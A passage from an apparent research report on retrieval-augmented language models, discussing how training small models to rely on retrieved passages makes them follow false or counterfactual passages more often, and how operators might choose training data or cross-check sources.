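These results suggest that this training is risky for a system whose passages may be false. The trained model followed counterfactual passages three times as often as before, and the share of cases in which it gave its remembered answer fell from 38.5% to 3.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning had nearly the same effect, so the risk is not specific to memory suppression. The untrained model gave neither the passage's answer nor its remembered one in about 35% of cases, so some of the increase in following passages may come from clearer or better-formatted answers. The fall in remembered answers is harder to explain that way.

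Training a small model to use passages can therefore make it much easier to mislead, but the outcome depends on the training examples. Amiraz and colleagues found that training on distracting passages made models more accurate when no passage was relevant. They did not test those models on passages that assert a specific falsehood, and there is little reason to expect the same benefit, since a model needs either a reliable memory or another source to reject an edited passage like the one about Anne Archer. The search-trained agents described earlier may also have had high misleading rates because they were trained to follow passages.

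An operator could therefore choose training examples to suit the documents. If the collection is a company's own manuals, following a passage over memory is usually right, and the main danger is that the search fails to find the relevant passage. Contradictions are common in pages from the open web. Setiawan cites a finding that about a quarter of contexts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information, and suggests checking whether passages agree or running a second, independent search. Either would supply the outside evidence that the closed-book comparison lacked, but Setiawan did not test either.
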